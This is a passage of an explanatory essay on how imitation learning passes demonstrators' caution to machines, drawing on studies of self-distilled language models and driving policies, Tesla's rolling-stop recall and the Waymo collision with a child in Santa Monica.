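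Christiano falls back on having the machine maximise something, such as an inferred reward function or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Gao also sees an advantage in reinforcement learning, because an overconfident or underconfident agent earns less reward. But a machine may score well on an imperfect reward in ways nobody wanted. Engineers often guard against this by penalising KL divergence from the cloned model. Gao objects that the usual penalty discourages a useful change in confidence as much as any other change.

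### Searching that nobody demonstrates

A demonstrator who knows the answer has no reason to search for it, so her recordings never show how to search. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there. The imitator can see only a short distance, so it should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but it never sees a demonstrator turn back.

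If the imitator has no memory and cannot tell where on the line it is, the best copy steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If the line runs ten steps each way and the imitator sees one step ahead, it takes an average of 244 steps to arrive, compared with 19 for an agent that searches one end and then the other. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a similar problem for a fruit-picking robot that has no sense of touch and would have to explore by eye in ways its human demonstrators never need to.

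Recent work on language models comes close to testing Gao's argument directly. In self-distillation, one copy of a model acts as the demonstrator and receives extra information, such as a worked solution. Another copy learns to imitate it without that information. The copies start out identical, so they differ only in the information they receive.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. The demonstrator saw an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, while the imitator saw the whole picture, of which the detail typically took up about 1 per cent. Before imitation training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. Four published imitators used it on only 7 to 59 per cent of questions, and they agreed with false claims about pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. They had lost the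 habit of checking, but could still find the right detail when the experimenters forced them to zoom.

Dai and colleagues split the imitator's error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, \bar{T}) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{T} \,\|\, p)$$

Here $T$ is the demonstrator's distribution over answers, $p$ is the imitator's, and $\bar{T}$ is the average of $T$ over all the cases that look the same to the imitator. Training can shrink the last term to zero, but the term before it shrinks only if the imitator gets more information. For the clerk's parcels, that term stays at 0.61 nats however many labels the model trains on.

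Expressions of doubt can disappear too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a model's answers to maths problems. The model used an average of 182.5 per answer when it worked alone and 8.8 when it was given the solution. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written unaided or all written with the solution. Its score on a set of competition problems fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2 per cent after training on those written with the solution. The latter were also about a sixth as long, so missing steps may have contributed to the lower score as well as missing doubt.

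The evidence on stated confidence is less clear. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-distillation raised one model's accuracy on science questions from 31 to 49 per cent and its average stated confidence from 90 to 97 per cent. The model was already badly overconfident before self-distillation, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrowed. When the researchers replaced the demonstrator's confidence with the imitator's own success rate, the imitator's stated confidence dropped to 38 per cent, somewhat below its accuracy.

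*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on driving in a simulator. The demonstrator was a program that received the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so it could drive safely with very small margins. The imitator had to rely on sensors such as cameras. The researchers withheld from the demonstrator any information the imitator's sensors could not pick up. They also made the demonstrator more careful, so that it slowed down at night and in heavy rain and left more room for oncoming cars when turning. The demonstrator's driving score stayed the same, but the imitator's rose from about 22.5 to 34 on long routes and by little more than a point on short ones. The researchers made both changes at once, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

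If differences in information cause these failures, removing those differences should prevent the failures. In *RAIL* (2026), four standard imitation methods did poorly when the imitator saw less than the demonstrator, but all four matched or approached the demonstrator once the imitator had equivalent information.

### Caution attached to the wrong cue

An imitator can also learn to be cautious for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light alone predicts her braking, so the car learns to brake when it is on. When the car drives itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian. A car trained with the dashboard covered would have to rely on the view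 of the pedestrian instead.

De Haan and colleagues cite a video game experiment as evidence that this happens in realistic driving. Two networks of the same design learned to drive, but only one had a record of the car's recent positions. That network better predicted the demonstrator's actions on recordings it had not seen. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

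Wrong cues can also cause over-caution. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that simulated cars trained by imitation stopped too often and had trouble starting again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary for the next moment, so the imitator treats low speed as a reason not to accelerate. It may therefore stay stopped because it is already stopped, even without the red light that would make a person wait. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this habit of repeating the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

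Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the imitator in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything relevant, so it would learn the right policy with enough varied data and a flexible enough model. They blame covariate shift. The imitator brakes once by mistake, sees that it has just braked, and brakes again. They accept that an imitator that cannot observe a relevant cause would perform poorly even with unlimited data.

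*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) constructs such a case based on researchers' drone footage of motorways. A driver responds to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone cannot see that light. In the paper's simplified model, the driver always makes the right choice and scores 1. To an observer who cannot see the light, her choices look like coin flips, so a perfect copy scores 0.5. The paper also proves when copying works despite a hidden cause. If the tail light affected only what the driver did, and not which action was best, the copy would do as well as she does.

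A machine can also draw false conclusions about other drivers when a signal is hidden from it. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives the example of a car in a slower lane that indicates before it pulls out, so the driver behind it in the fast lane slows down. The drone filming them does not record the indicator. In the footage, it looks as if the car pulls out only when the driver behind slows down, so a machine might conclude that it can keep its speed and the other car will wait, which could cause a crash.

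Researchers have since found remedies for particular cases. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking to point the imitator to the right cues. According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), an imitator that lacks some of the context has to interact with its environment during training to avoid getting stuck repeating itself. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that some newer robot policies have the opposite fault, often making too little use of their past actions. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, conclude that each form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, apart from the burdensome general remedy of asking the demonstrator for corrections during training.

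### Which errors go unnoticed

Whether copying makes an imitator over-cautious or under-cautious depends on what the demonstrator did as well as on who is more able.

| | The demonstrator went ahead | The demonstrator held back |
|---|---|---|
| **The imitator knows or can do less** | Under-caution: it acts on a guess, like the model that labels parcels | Either error: it cannot see her reason, so it may hold back at the wrong times |
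| **The imitator knows or can do more** | Under-caution if it detects a danger that she missed; otherwise little harm | Over-caution: it checks what it already knows |

The robot from Osa and colleagues that keeps making a needless detour belongs in the top right. A car whose radar detects a pedestrian in fog belongs in the bottom left. If the drivers it learned from could not see pedestrians in fog and drove on, an exact copy drives on too, even though those drivers would have braked if they had had the car's radar.

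Over-caution usually has noticeable effects, such as phone calls, delays and drivers honking behind a stopped car. People may still not recognise it as over-caution, because they would have to know what the machine could safely have done instead.

Under-caution is harder to notice before it does harm. Engineers commonly test a cloned model by comparing its actions with recordings of the demonstrator that were not used in its training, and an under-cautious copy can do well on that test because the demonstrator acted the same way. If 42 parcels in 100 went astray, the shop would hear about it within days, but if the missing fact mattered in only one order in 10,000, the model could work for months before a customer complained.

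## Do driving systems trained on human driving inherit human margins?

Researchers have trained driving systems on recordings of human driving alone, on recordings combined with a reward function, and on a reward function alone. Human data clearly changes how fast a system drives and how readily it gives way. It is less clear whether the data also makes a machine with faster reflexes keep a gap sized for human ones, because none of the studies below varies the machine's reflexes and measures the gap.

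### Adding a reward to imitation

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), engineers at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, report in *ChauffeurNet* that behaviour cloning could not cope with complex traffic, even with 30 million examples. They therefore altered some recordings so that the car collided or left the road, and penalised the network for those outcomes.

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared imitation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two, using more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Their reward function only penalises danger. The part that deals with collisions is

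$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\; 0)$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. A car two metres away loses nothing, while a car 30 centimetres away loses 0.7 points at every step. A similar term keeps the car a metre from the edge of the road. The engineers chose the one-metre margin themselves, so the drivers' own margins enter only through imitation.

The table shows how the systems did after training on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A system fails if it collides with something or leaves the road during a run of about ten seconds. Progress is the distance it covers as a share of the human driver's distance.

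| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination did best in the hardest scenes, where human examples are scarce. Across all scenes, imitation with practice did about as well and drove farther. The system that learned only from the reward was the slowest, probably because it earned nothing for making progress. In one scene it slowed in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. Adding human data made it faster and safer.

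The other cars in these tests replayed recorded movements and could not react. If the test car did something the original driver had not done, another car might drive into it. This happened in 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified for the combined system, and in 6 of 40 for imitation with practice. A car in replayed traffic can therefore crash because it keeps a different margin from the human driver's, even if real drivers would have adjusted to it. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, note that training in such traffic can give a car an "excessive fear of rear collisions", which is over-caution that comes from the simulator.

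### Learning to drive without people

In self-play, one policy controls all the cars in a simulation and learns by trial and error, so the traffic around each car improves as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used this method at Apple to train a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*).

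The reward has nine terms, including points for reaching a destination and penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights. Many of the weights differ from car to car. Cars drive aggressively when their collision penalty is small and conservatively when it is large. The cars also differ in size, acceleration and steering response, which the policy receives as inputs. It can squeeze a narrow car past an obstacle, turn a compact car around in a single sweep and make a three-point turn with a longer one.

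In the notation $m(v, c)$ from earlier, the weights stand for the values $v$, and the car's size and handling are part of its abilities $c$. GIGAFLOW learns a suitable margin for each combination, and human reflexes don't affect these margins. But reaction time doesn't vary, so the results don't show how the margin would change if a car reacted faster.

When all cars were set to put safety first, a car averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is loose because the simulated cars encountered only one another.

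This caution took a good deal of human design. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues occasionally prevented up to 5 per cent of the cars from seeing other vehicles and had up to 10 per cent brake at random, so that the rest would learn not to rely on others. They also kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, because a learner that values early rewards more than late ones might otherwise have gained more by running a long red light than by waiting.

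Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a car. The simulated cars learned to avoid each other without learning who should go first. In 63 scenes, two cars would have collided at a junction if neither had changed speed. None collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the give-way lines changed the outcome in only one scene.

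Pedestrians fared worse, with the policy stopping for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually drove past behind them, but in 15 per cent of cases it drove across in front. Passing close behind someone can be safe if the car has their exact position and they keep walking. In the simulation, the car had every position exactly and pedestrians always kept walking. A real car can rely on neither, so it would need a wider margin than the simulated one.

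### Half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small amount of human driving data changes self-play. The reward gives a car one point for reaching its destination and takes one away for a collision or for leaving the road. This kind of reward is called sparse because most of what the car does gets no score, including following distance, giving way and comfort.

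They first trained a behaviour-cloning policy on recordings of expert drivers who were driving Waymo's cars by hand. They then froze this policy, $\tau$, and trained a new policy, $\pi_\theta$, by self-play while penalising it for moving too far from the clone:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

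Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, where $o$ is what the car observes and $\lambda$, set at 0.075, weights the penalty. The penalty grows when the new policy gives a low probability to actions that the clone would probably take. It applies in every situation the new policy encounters, including ones the human drivers never met. *SPACeR (2025)* had already tied self-play to an imitation model, but used a much larger one trained on the whole Waymo dataset.

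The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic. For comparison, they tested SMART, an imitation system trained on all 52 days of driving in the dataset and then refined in simulation. They counted a collision as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

| Human driving used | Method | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
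|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with clone | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with clone | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with clone | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with clone | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation (SMART) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, although the cars left the road about twice as often. Even the best collision rate, 0.6 per cent of scenes, is far too high for a real road. The 10,000 scenes add up to 25 hours, so that rate means one at-fault collision about every 25 minutes.

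On its own, the clone trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination safely in only 37 per cent of scenes, compared with 97 per cent for the policy that combined it with self-play. The final policy must therefore have learned most of its skill from self-play, while the clone influenced how the policy used that skill.

### What the human data restored

Without human data, the cars sped through narrow gaps and cut in front of others. With it, they waited for others to pass, left more room when following and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues judged this from videos and did not measure following distance. They measured trip time, which averaged 3.8 seconds without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. The cars also crashed less violently with human data. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent,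 or from about 50 such collisions to one over the 10,000 scenes.

The reward explains much of the hurry. The discount used in training cuts the value of the point for arriving by 1 per cent with every step, so the point is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. An agent would gain by taking the faster trip even if hurrying added an 8 per cent chance of a crash that also lost it the point for arriving, a risk no sensible driver would take to save 2.6 seconds.

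The car that learned without human data left narrow margins at least partly because its reward penalized crashes too little and delays too much. It was therefore not driving as a careful person with a machine's reflexes would. Much of what the human data restored was probably values, such as patience and a strong dislike of crashing.

The data may have restored an allowance for slow reflexes as well. The simulated car makes a new decision every tenth of a second and knows the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles. The expert drivers needed longer to react, and the penalty pulls the car towards their following distance regardless of why they kept it. The researchers did not vary the car's reaction time, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

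In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, by contrast, the car trained only on reward was slow, and imitation made it faster. In both experiments, human data brought the car's pace closer to a human driver's. Whether this slowed the car or sped it up depended on what the reward had left out.

Replayed drivers do not react, so some of the improvement may come from fitting in with the recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies on the 200 scenes where the car's path most often crossed those of others. In replayed traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 4.9 per cent without human data to 2.8 per cent with three hours of it. When the other cars could react, by following a simple rule for keeping a safe gap, three hours of data reduced the rate only from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent. Half an hour of data reduced it to 2.8 per cent, still a smaller improvement than in replayed traffic.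 SMART's rate in the replayed version of these scenes was 2.7 per cent, so it had no disadvantage there.

Waiting can also be dangerous in replayed traffic, because the car behind may not stop. In the main test, collisions that were not the car's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent of scenes when training included half an hour of human data. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in these figures, but we would expect it if a car that waited more got in the way of replayed cars that could not react to it.

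### Speed and spacing

*Plan-R1 (2025)* reports that two planners trained only on expert driving copied the experts' speeding. Its own planner also learned from experts at first, but was then trained further with a rule-based reward, and it kept to the speed limit. Speeding is easy to correct this way because engineers can put the limit into a reward, but they have no such number for how much of a two-second following gap makes up for slow human reflexes.

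A person's speed may also reflect the limits of her vehicle. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers (2026)* describes a planner for small vehicles that travel side by side. The human drivers kept 1.09 metres apart in a clear aisle and 0.99 metres at an obstacle, and the researchers check the planner against these distances. The drivers' speeds bunched at 1.24 metres per second because a governor stopped the vehicles from going faster, and the researchers note that this speed was "not a preference". A planner that copied it would go no faster in a vehicle without a governor, even if the drivers would have.

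Inverse reinforcement learning does not always avoid this problem, though it is meant to. The planner that Tomov and colleagues tested on public roads in Las Vegas searches for promising, safe paths, then chooses among them with a scoring function learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving. During training, the path closest to the expert's counts as the right answer, and errors in speed count five times as much as errors in position. The function therefore learns how closely a path resembles the expert's driving, but does not separately learn how much the expert minded delay or danger. If several gaps are safe for the car, the planner will tend to choose the one closest to the expert's.

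Researchers still disagree about how much training with rewards adds to imitation. *GGDriver (2026)* learns from human driving alone. On a Waymo test that scores planned paths by human raters' preferences, it outscored every method it was compared with, including some also trained with rewards. In a separate simulated driving test, where its mistakes affected what happened next, it succeeded on 45 per cent of routes. Human raters may well prefer human margins, so a high score on the Waymo test does not show that those margins suit the machine.

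None of these studies separately tests whether margins are fitted to the machine's abilities. A direct test would train several cars on the same recordings, give them different reaction times and compare the gaps they keep. Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, the cars that react faster could safely keep shorter gaps. If they all kept the human gap, they would have inherited the allowance humans make for their own slow reflexes.

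### Tesla's rolling stops

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely. Tesla once programmed its cars to do the same. In early 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because a feature of its Full Self-Driving Beta software let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The cars did so only if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had low speed limits. Engineers had written these conditions into the software, so the cars had not learned this behavior from recordings of human drivers. Tesla turned the feature off with a software update.

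Version 12 of the software, which reached customers in 2024, learns much more of its driving from people. Tesla's release notes describe it as a single neural network, trained end to end on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. End-to-end training means that one network learns the whole task, from camera images to driving. If most drivers in the clips rolled through stop signs, a network that copied them faithfully would too, unless Tesla corrected the habit, for example by choosing clips of drivers who stopped. Tesla has not released the clips, so outsiders cannot count how many drivers stopped fully.

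Incident reports do not show whether driving systems inherit human margins either. In October 2025 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully or misread the signal. It also lists six crashes in which a car entered a junction against a red light. The notice does not discuss how Tesla trained the software. At least some of the cars stopped completely and then drove through the red light. Few people do that on purpose, so a copied habit is unlikely to explain those cases.

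A car can also learn rolling stops without any human example. The policy that Sisask and colleagues trained had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and it stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. They watched recordings of 117 violations in a simulator whose rules require a stop. In 62 per cent, no other vehicle was there or the car had no need to interact with one. In 14 per cent, the car created a dangerous situation by not stopping.

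A full stop gives a person time to look both ways. A car with cameras on every side may need less time, so a full stop could be over-cautious for it, although the law still requires one. A driver who rolls through a junction has usually looked first and seen that it was empty. A car that copies her speed but fails to detect a cyclist she would have seen is under-cautious.

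## How careful should a robotaxi be if it reacts faster than a person?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had done better than an attentive person would have, while the road safety regulator NHTSA asked whether the car had been careful enough before it needed to brake. Somebody has to decide how much faster a car should drive because it reacts more quickly than a person.

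### The collision in Santa Monica

The collision happened at about half past eight, while parents were dropping off their children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed it from video. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran across the road in front of it. The next vehicle, a large SUV, stood between her and the approaching car. The car's front right headlight hit her, so she had almost crossed its path.

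Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. It braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. The Robot Report objected that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

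NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency set out to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. Investigators also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

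The car was within the 25-mile-per-hour limit where it hit the girl, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds at the car's speed. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not include the car's speed inside that zone or determine the probable cause. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no result.

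### Reaction time and approach speed

We can estimate how much the car's reactions and its approach speed each mattered. If the car reacted in 0.2 seconds and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, it must have detected the girl about 5.1 metres away to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour by the time it reached her. A person who braked just as hard but started 0.3 seconds later would have hit her at 14 miles per hour, which matches Waymo's figure. The table shows how fast the car and the person would each have hit her at other approach speeds.

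| Approach speed | Car (reacts in 0.2 s) | Attentive person (reacts in 0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The car could have stopped in time from about 16 miles per hour, one less than its actual speed, and the person from a little under 13. Quicker reactions therefore raised the speed from which a driver could stop in time on this street by about 3 miles per hour. They would hardly have helped at the legal limit of 25, where the person would have hit the girl before starting to brake and the car would have hit her at 21.

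These reaction times are guesses, and Waymo's speeds are approximate. If both reaction times were half a second longer and the girl had come out farther away to match, the safe speeds would rise by about one mile per hour at most. A slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl might already have been out of its way.

Slowing from 17 to 15 miles per hour would have added only three and a half seconds over 200 metres. A driver who values her time as most people do would probably accept that delay on a street where a child may run out from behind a queue of cars, even if she had a machine's reflexes.

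In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. This is a good reason to prefer the Waymo to a typical driver. But NHTSA asked whether the car was careful enough, and a typical driver may not be careful enough to serve as the standard.

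### What Waymo's human benchmarks simulate

Waymo uses simulated human drivers to judge how well its cars avoid crashes. The older one, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), is sober and awake and never looks away from the road ahead. All real drivers look away sometimes, so nobody performs this well all the time.

To use NIEON, engineers start with a dangerous situation, such as a cyclist coming out from behind a parked truck. They may record it on the road, stage it on a test track or build it in simulation. NIEON estimates when an attentive driver would respond, measured from when events depart from what the driver expected. The engineers then compare crashes and the risk of serious injury for the simulated driver and for Waymo's software. Waymo reports that its software does at least as well as NIEON.

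In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Waymo says that NIEON models when a person reacts, whereas ReD also models what the person does next, including changes of plan along the way. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works:

1. The simulated driver judges the distance and speed of the car ahead from how large it looks and how fast its image grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
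2. It predicts many possible paths for the other car, and favours those that obey the rules of the road.
3. It keeps a running total of how badly its current plan suits the situation. When the total passes a threshold, it makes a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of new plans. The best one balances keeping up speed, staying in the lane, avoiding harsh braking or steering, preventing or softening a collision, and keeping a safe margin.
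5. It takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot from one pedal to the other.

In one simulation, two cars travelled at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver behind it took 1.4 seconds to start slowing down, with 0.6 seconds spent perceiving the braking, 0.6 deciding on a new plan and 0.2 moving its foot.

Schumann and colleagues deliberately built human weaknesses into their driving model. In a driving simulator, most people crashed when an oncoming car suddenly headed straight for them, and the model crashed in 82.3 per cent of its runs. When the researchers increased the number of plans the model compared tenfold, it crashed in 51.6 per cent. When they removed the threshold for making a new plan, so that the model could make one at every step, it avoided every crash in a junction test where people often crashed. The complete model reproduces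 what people can do in an emergency, so a machine with faster reactions ought to do better.

Beating the simulated person is little evidence that a car drove carefully beforehand. In the simulations of a car braking ahead, the driver's preferred speed is whatever speed the simulation starts with. Suppose Waymo's car had approached the girl at 25 miles per hour and the engineers had started the simulated person at 25 too. By the estimates above, the car would have hit her at 21 miles per hour and the simulated person at 25. The car would have won the comparison but injured her far more seriously than it did.

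*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a vehicle can cope with a dangerous situation and whether it can stay out of one. One of its examples of staying out of danger is not lingering in another car's blind spot, because that car's driver might change lanes without seeing the vehicle.

Waymo says that ReD can also model this kind of foresight. However, Schumann and colleagues tested it on three conflicts between vehicles: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing the centre line and a car failing to give way at a junction. They leave to future work how drivers notice a pedestrian moving in from the side and how drivers reason about several hidden road users. Both would matter in Santa Monica. An earlier model they built on simulates how people drive past things that block their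 view, so a benchmark for approach speed seems possible.

### The careful and competent driver

Waymo calls ReD a model of a "careful and competent" driver, a phrase that also appears in British law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act became law in May 2024, and in 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

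UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a similar standard. Its guidance on which crashes are avoidable includes a simple model of how a driver responds when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Like NIEON, this model mainly sets a standard for competence in an emergency. A careful driver would also leave room for cars that look likely to cut in, and would slow down outside a school.

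The British standard compares levels of safety, so it doesn't necessarily require a machine to drive at the speed a careful person would choose. In the Santa Monica example, the car at 15 miles per hour and the person at 12 both stop in time. But if the car uses its whole advantage in reaction time to go faster, as the Munich taxi drivers seem to have done with their better brakes, pedestrians are no safer than before.

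Whether 17 miles per hour was too fast depends on how fast a careful driver would go there with the car's reflexes. If she would pass the queue at 12 with her own reflexes, the car's would justify about 15. If she would pass it at 15 with her own, then 17 might be reasonable for the car. NIEON and ReD can't be used to settle this, because neither has been tested on how fast careful people drive past a line of cars outside a school. Engineers could measure this by recording careful drivers in that situation.

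### Wide gaps and frequent crashes

A robotaxi can also be too careful. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. They ran 40 car-following tests three times each, and in these 120 runs Autoware stayed between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds behind the car ahead. Both its cruising and its slowing down fell into the most cautious of the researchers' five categories every time.

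This gap did not come from imitation, but headways like these would reduce a lane's capacity whatever their origin. At 30 miles per hour, a lane can carry about 1,500 cars an hour with two-second gaps, about 620 with 5.5-second gaps, and about 370 with 9.4-second gaps.

Autoware was nevertheless dangerous. Liu and colleagues estimate that it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver. It failed eight of the fourteen kinds of test, and hit pedestrians in 79 per cent of the runs where they crossed outside a crosswalk. At marked crosswalks it never hit anyone, and it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path.

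The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so perception errors do not explain the crashes. One cause was how it handled right of way. On roundabouts, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver who was clearly going to pull out, and reacted only once the other car was in its path. Engineers who measured Autoware's caution by its headway alone would have thought it extremely safe, but a long gap to the car in front does not protect against a car coming from the side.

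### Drivers who cut in

When a car leaves a long gap ahead, other drivers may move into it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied lane changes in recordings made by Waymo's cars. In these recordings, drivers pulled in ahead of the Waymo 706 times and ahead of an ordinary car nearby 3,172 times. The median gap between the two cars was 7.58 metres when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when it was an ordinary car. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

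Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may take advantage of a car that they expect to give way. Or they may have noticed that Waymo's cars brake smoothly and reliably, and so judge correctly that a shorter gap is safe. The paper cites work by Adam Millard-Ball, who used game theory to analyse the first possibility. Someone who pushes in front of a human driver risks a crash because the human may not give way, but they can push in front of a machine that always gives way without that risk.

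The recordings cannot show which explanation is right. Gaps of under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymos, at 9.1 per cent of cases compared with 14.4 per cent. The drivers who pulled in ahead of a Waymo were also typically going about 7 kilometres per hour faster than it was, so the gap was growing. In some of Waymo's recordings, including those that Cornelisse and colleagues used to train their clone, people were driving the company's cars. In those recordings, other drivers may have reacted to the car's appearance or to its human driver's habits.

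Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep at least two more metres of space when another car may cut in. This would give them more time to respond, but the larger gap might also lead more drivers to cut in, and the driverless cars would have to drop back each time to restore it. A driver can discourage this by closing up a little, which a car with quick reactions can often do safely. A robotaxi may therefore need to set its gap based on how other drivers respond, as well as on its own reaction time and brakes.

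### A more assertive style

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had begun driving in a style the company called "confidently assertive". A car that gives way to everyone can wait a long time in city traffic and delay the people behind it, so some assertiveness can correct over-caution. Engineers can produce this style by changing a reward or a rule, as well as by training on bolder human drivers, so the style alone is not evidence that the cars copied their safety margins from human drivers.

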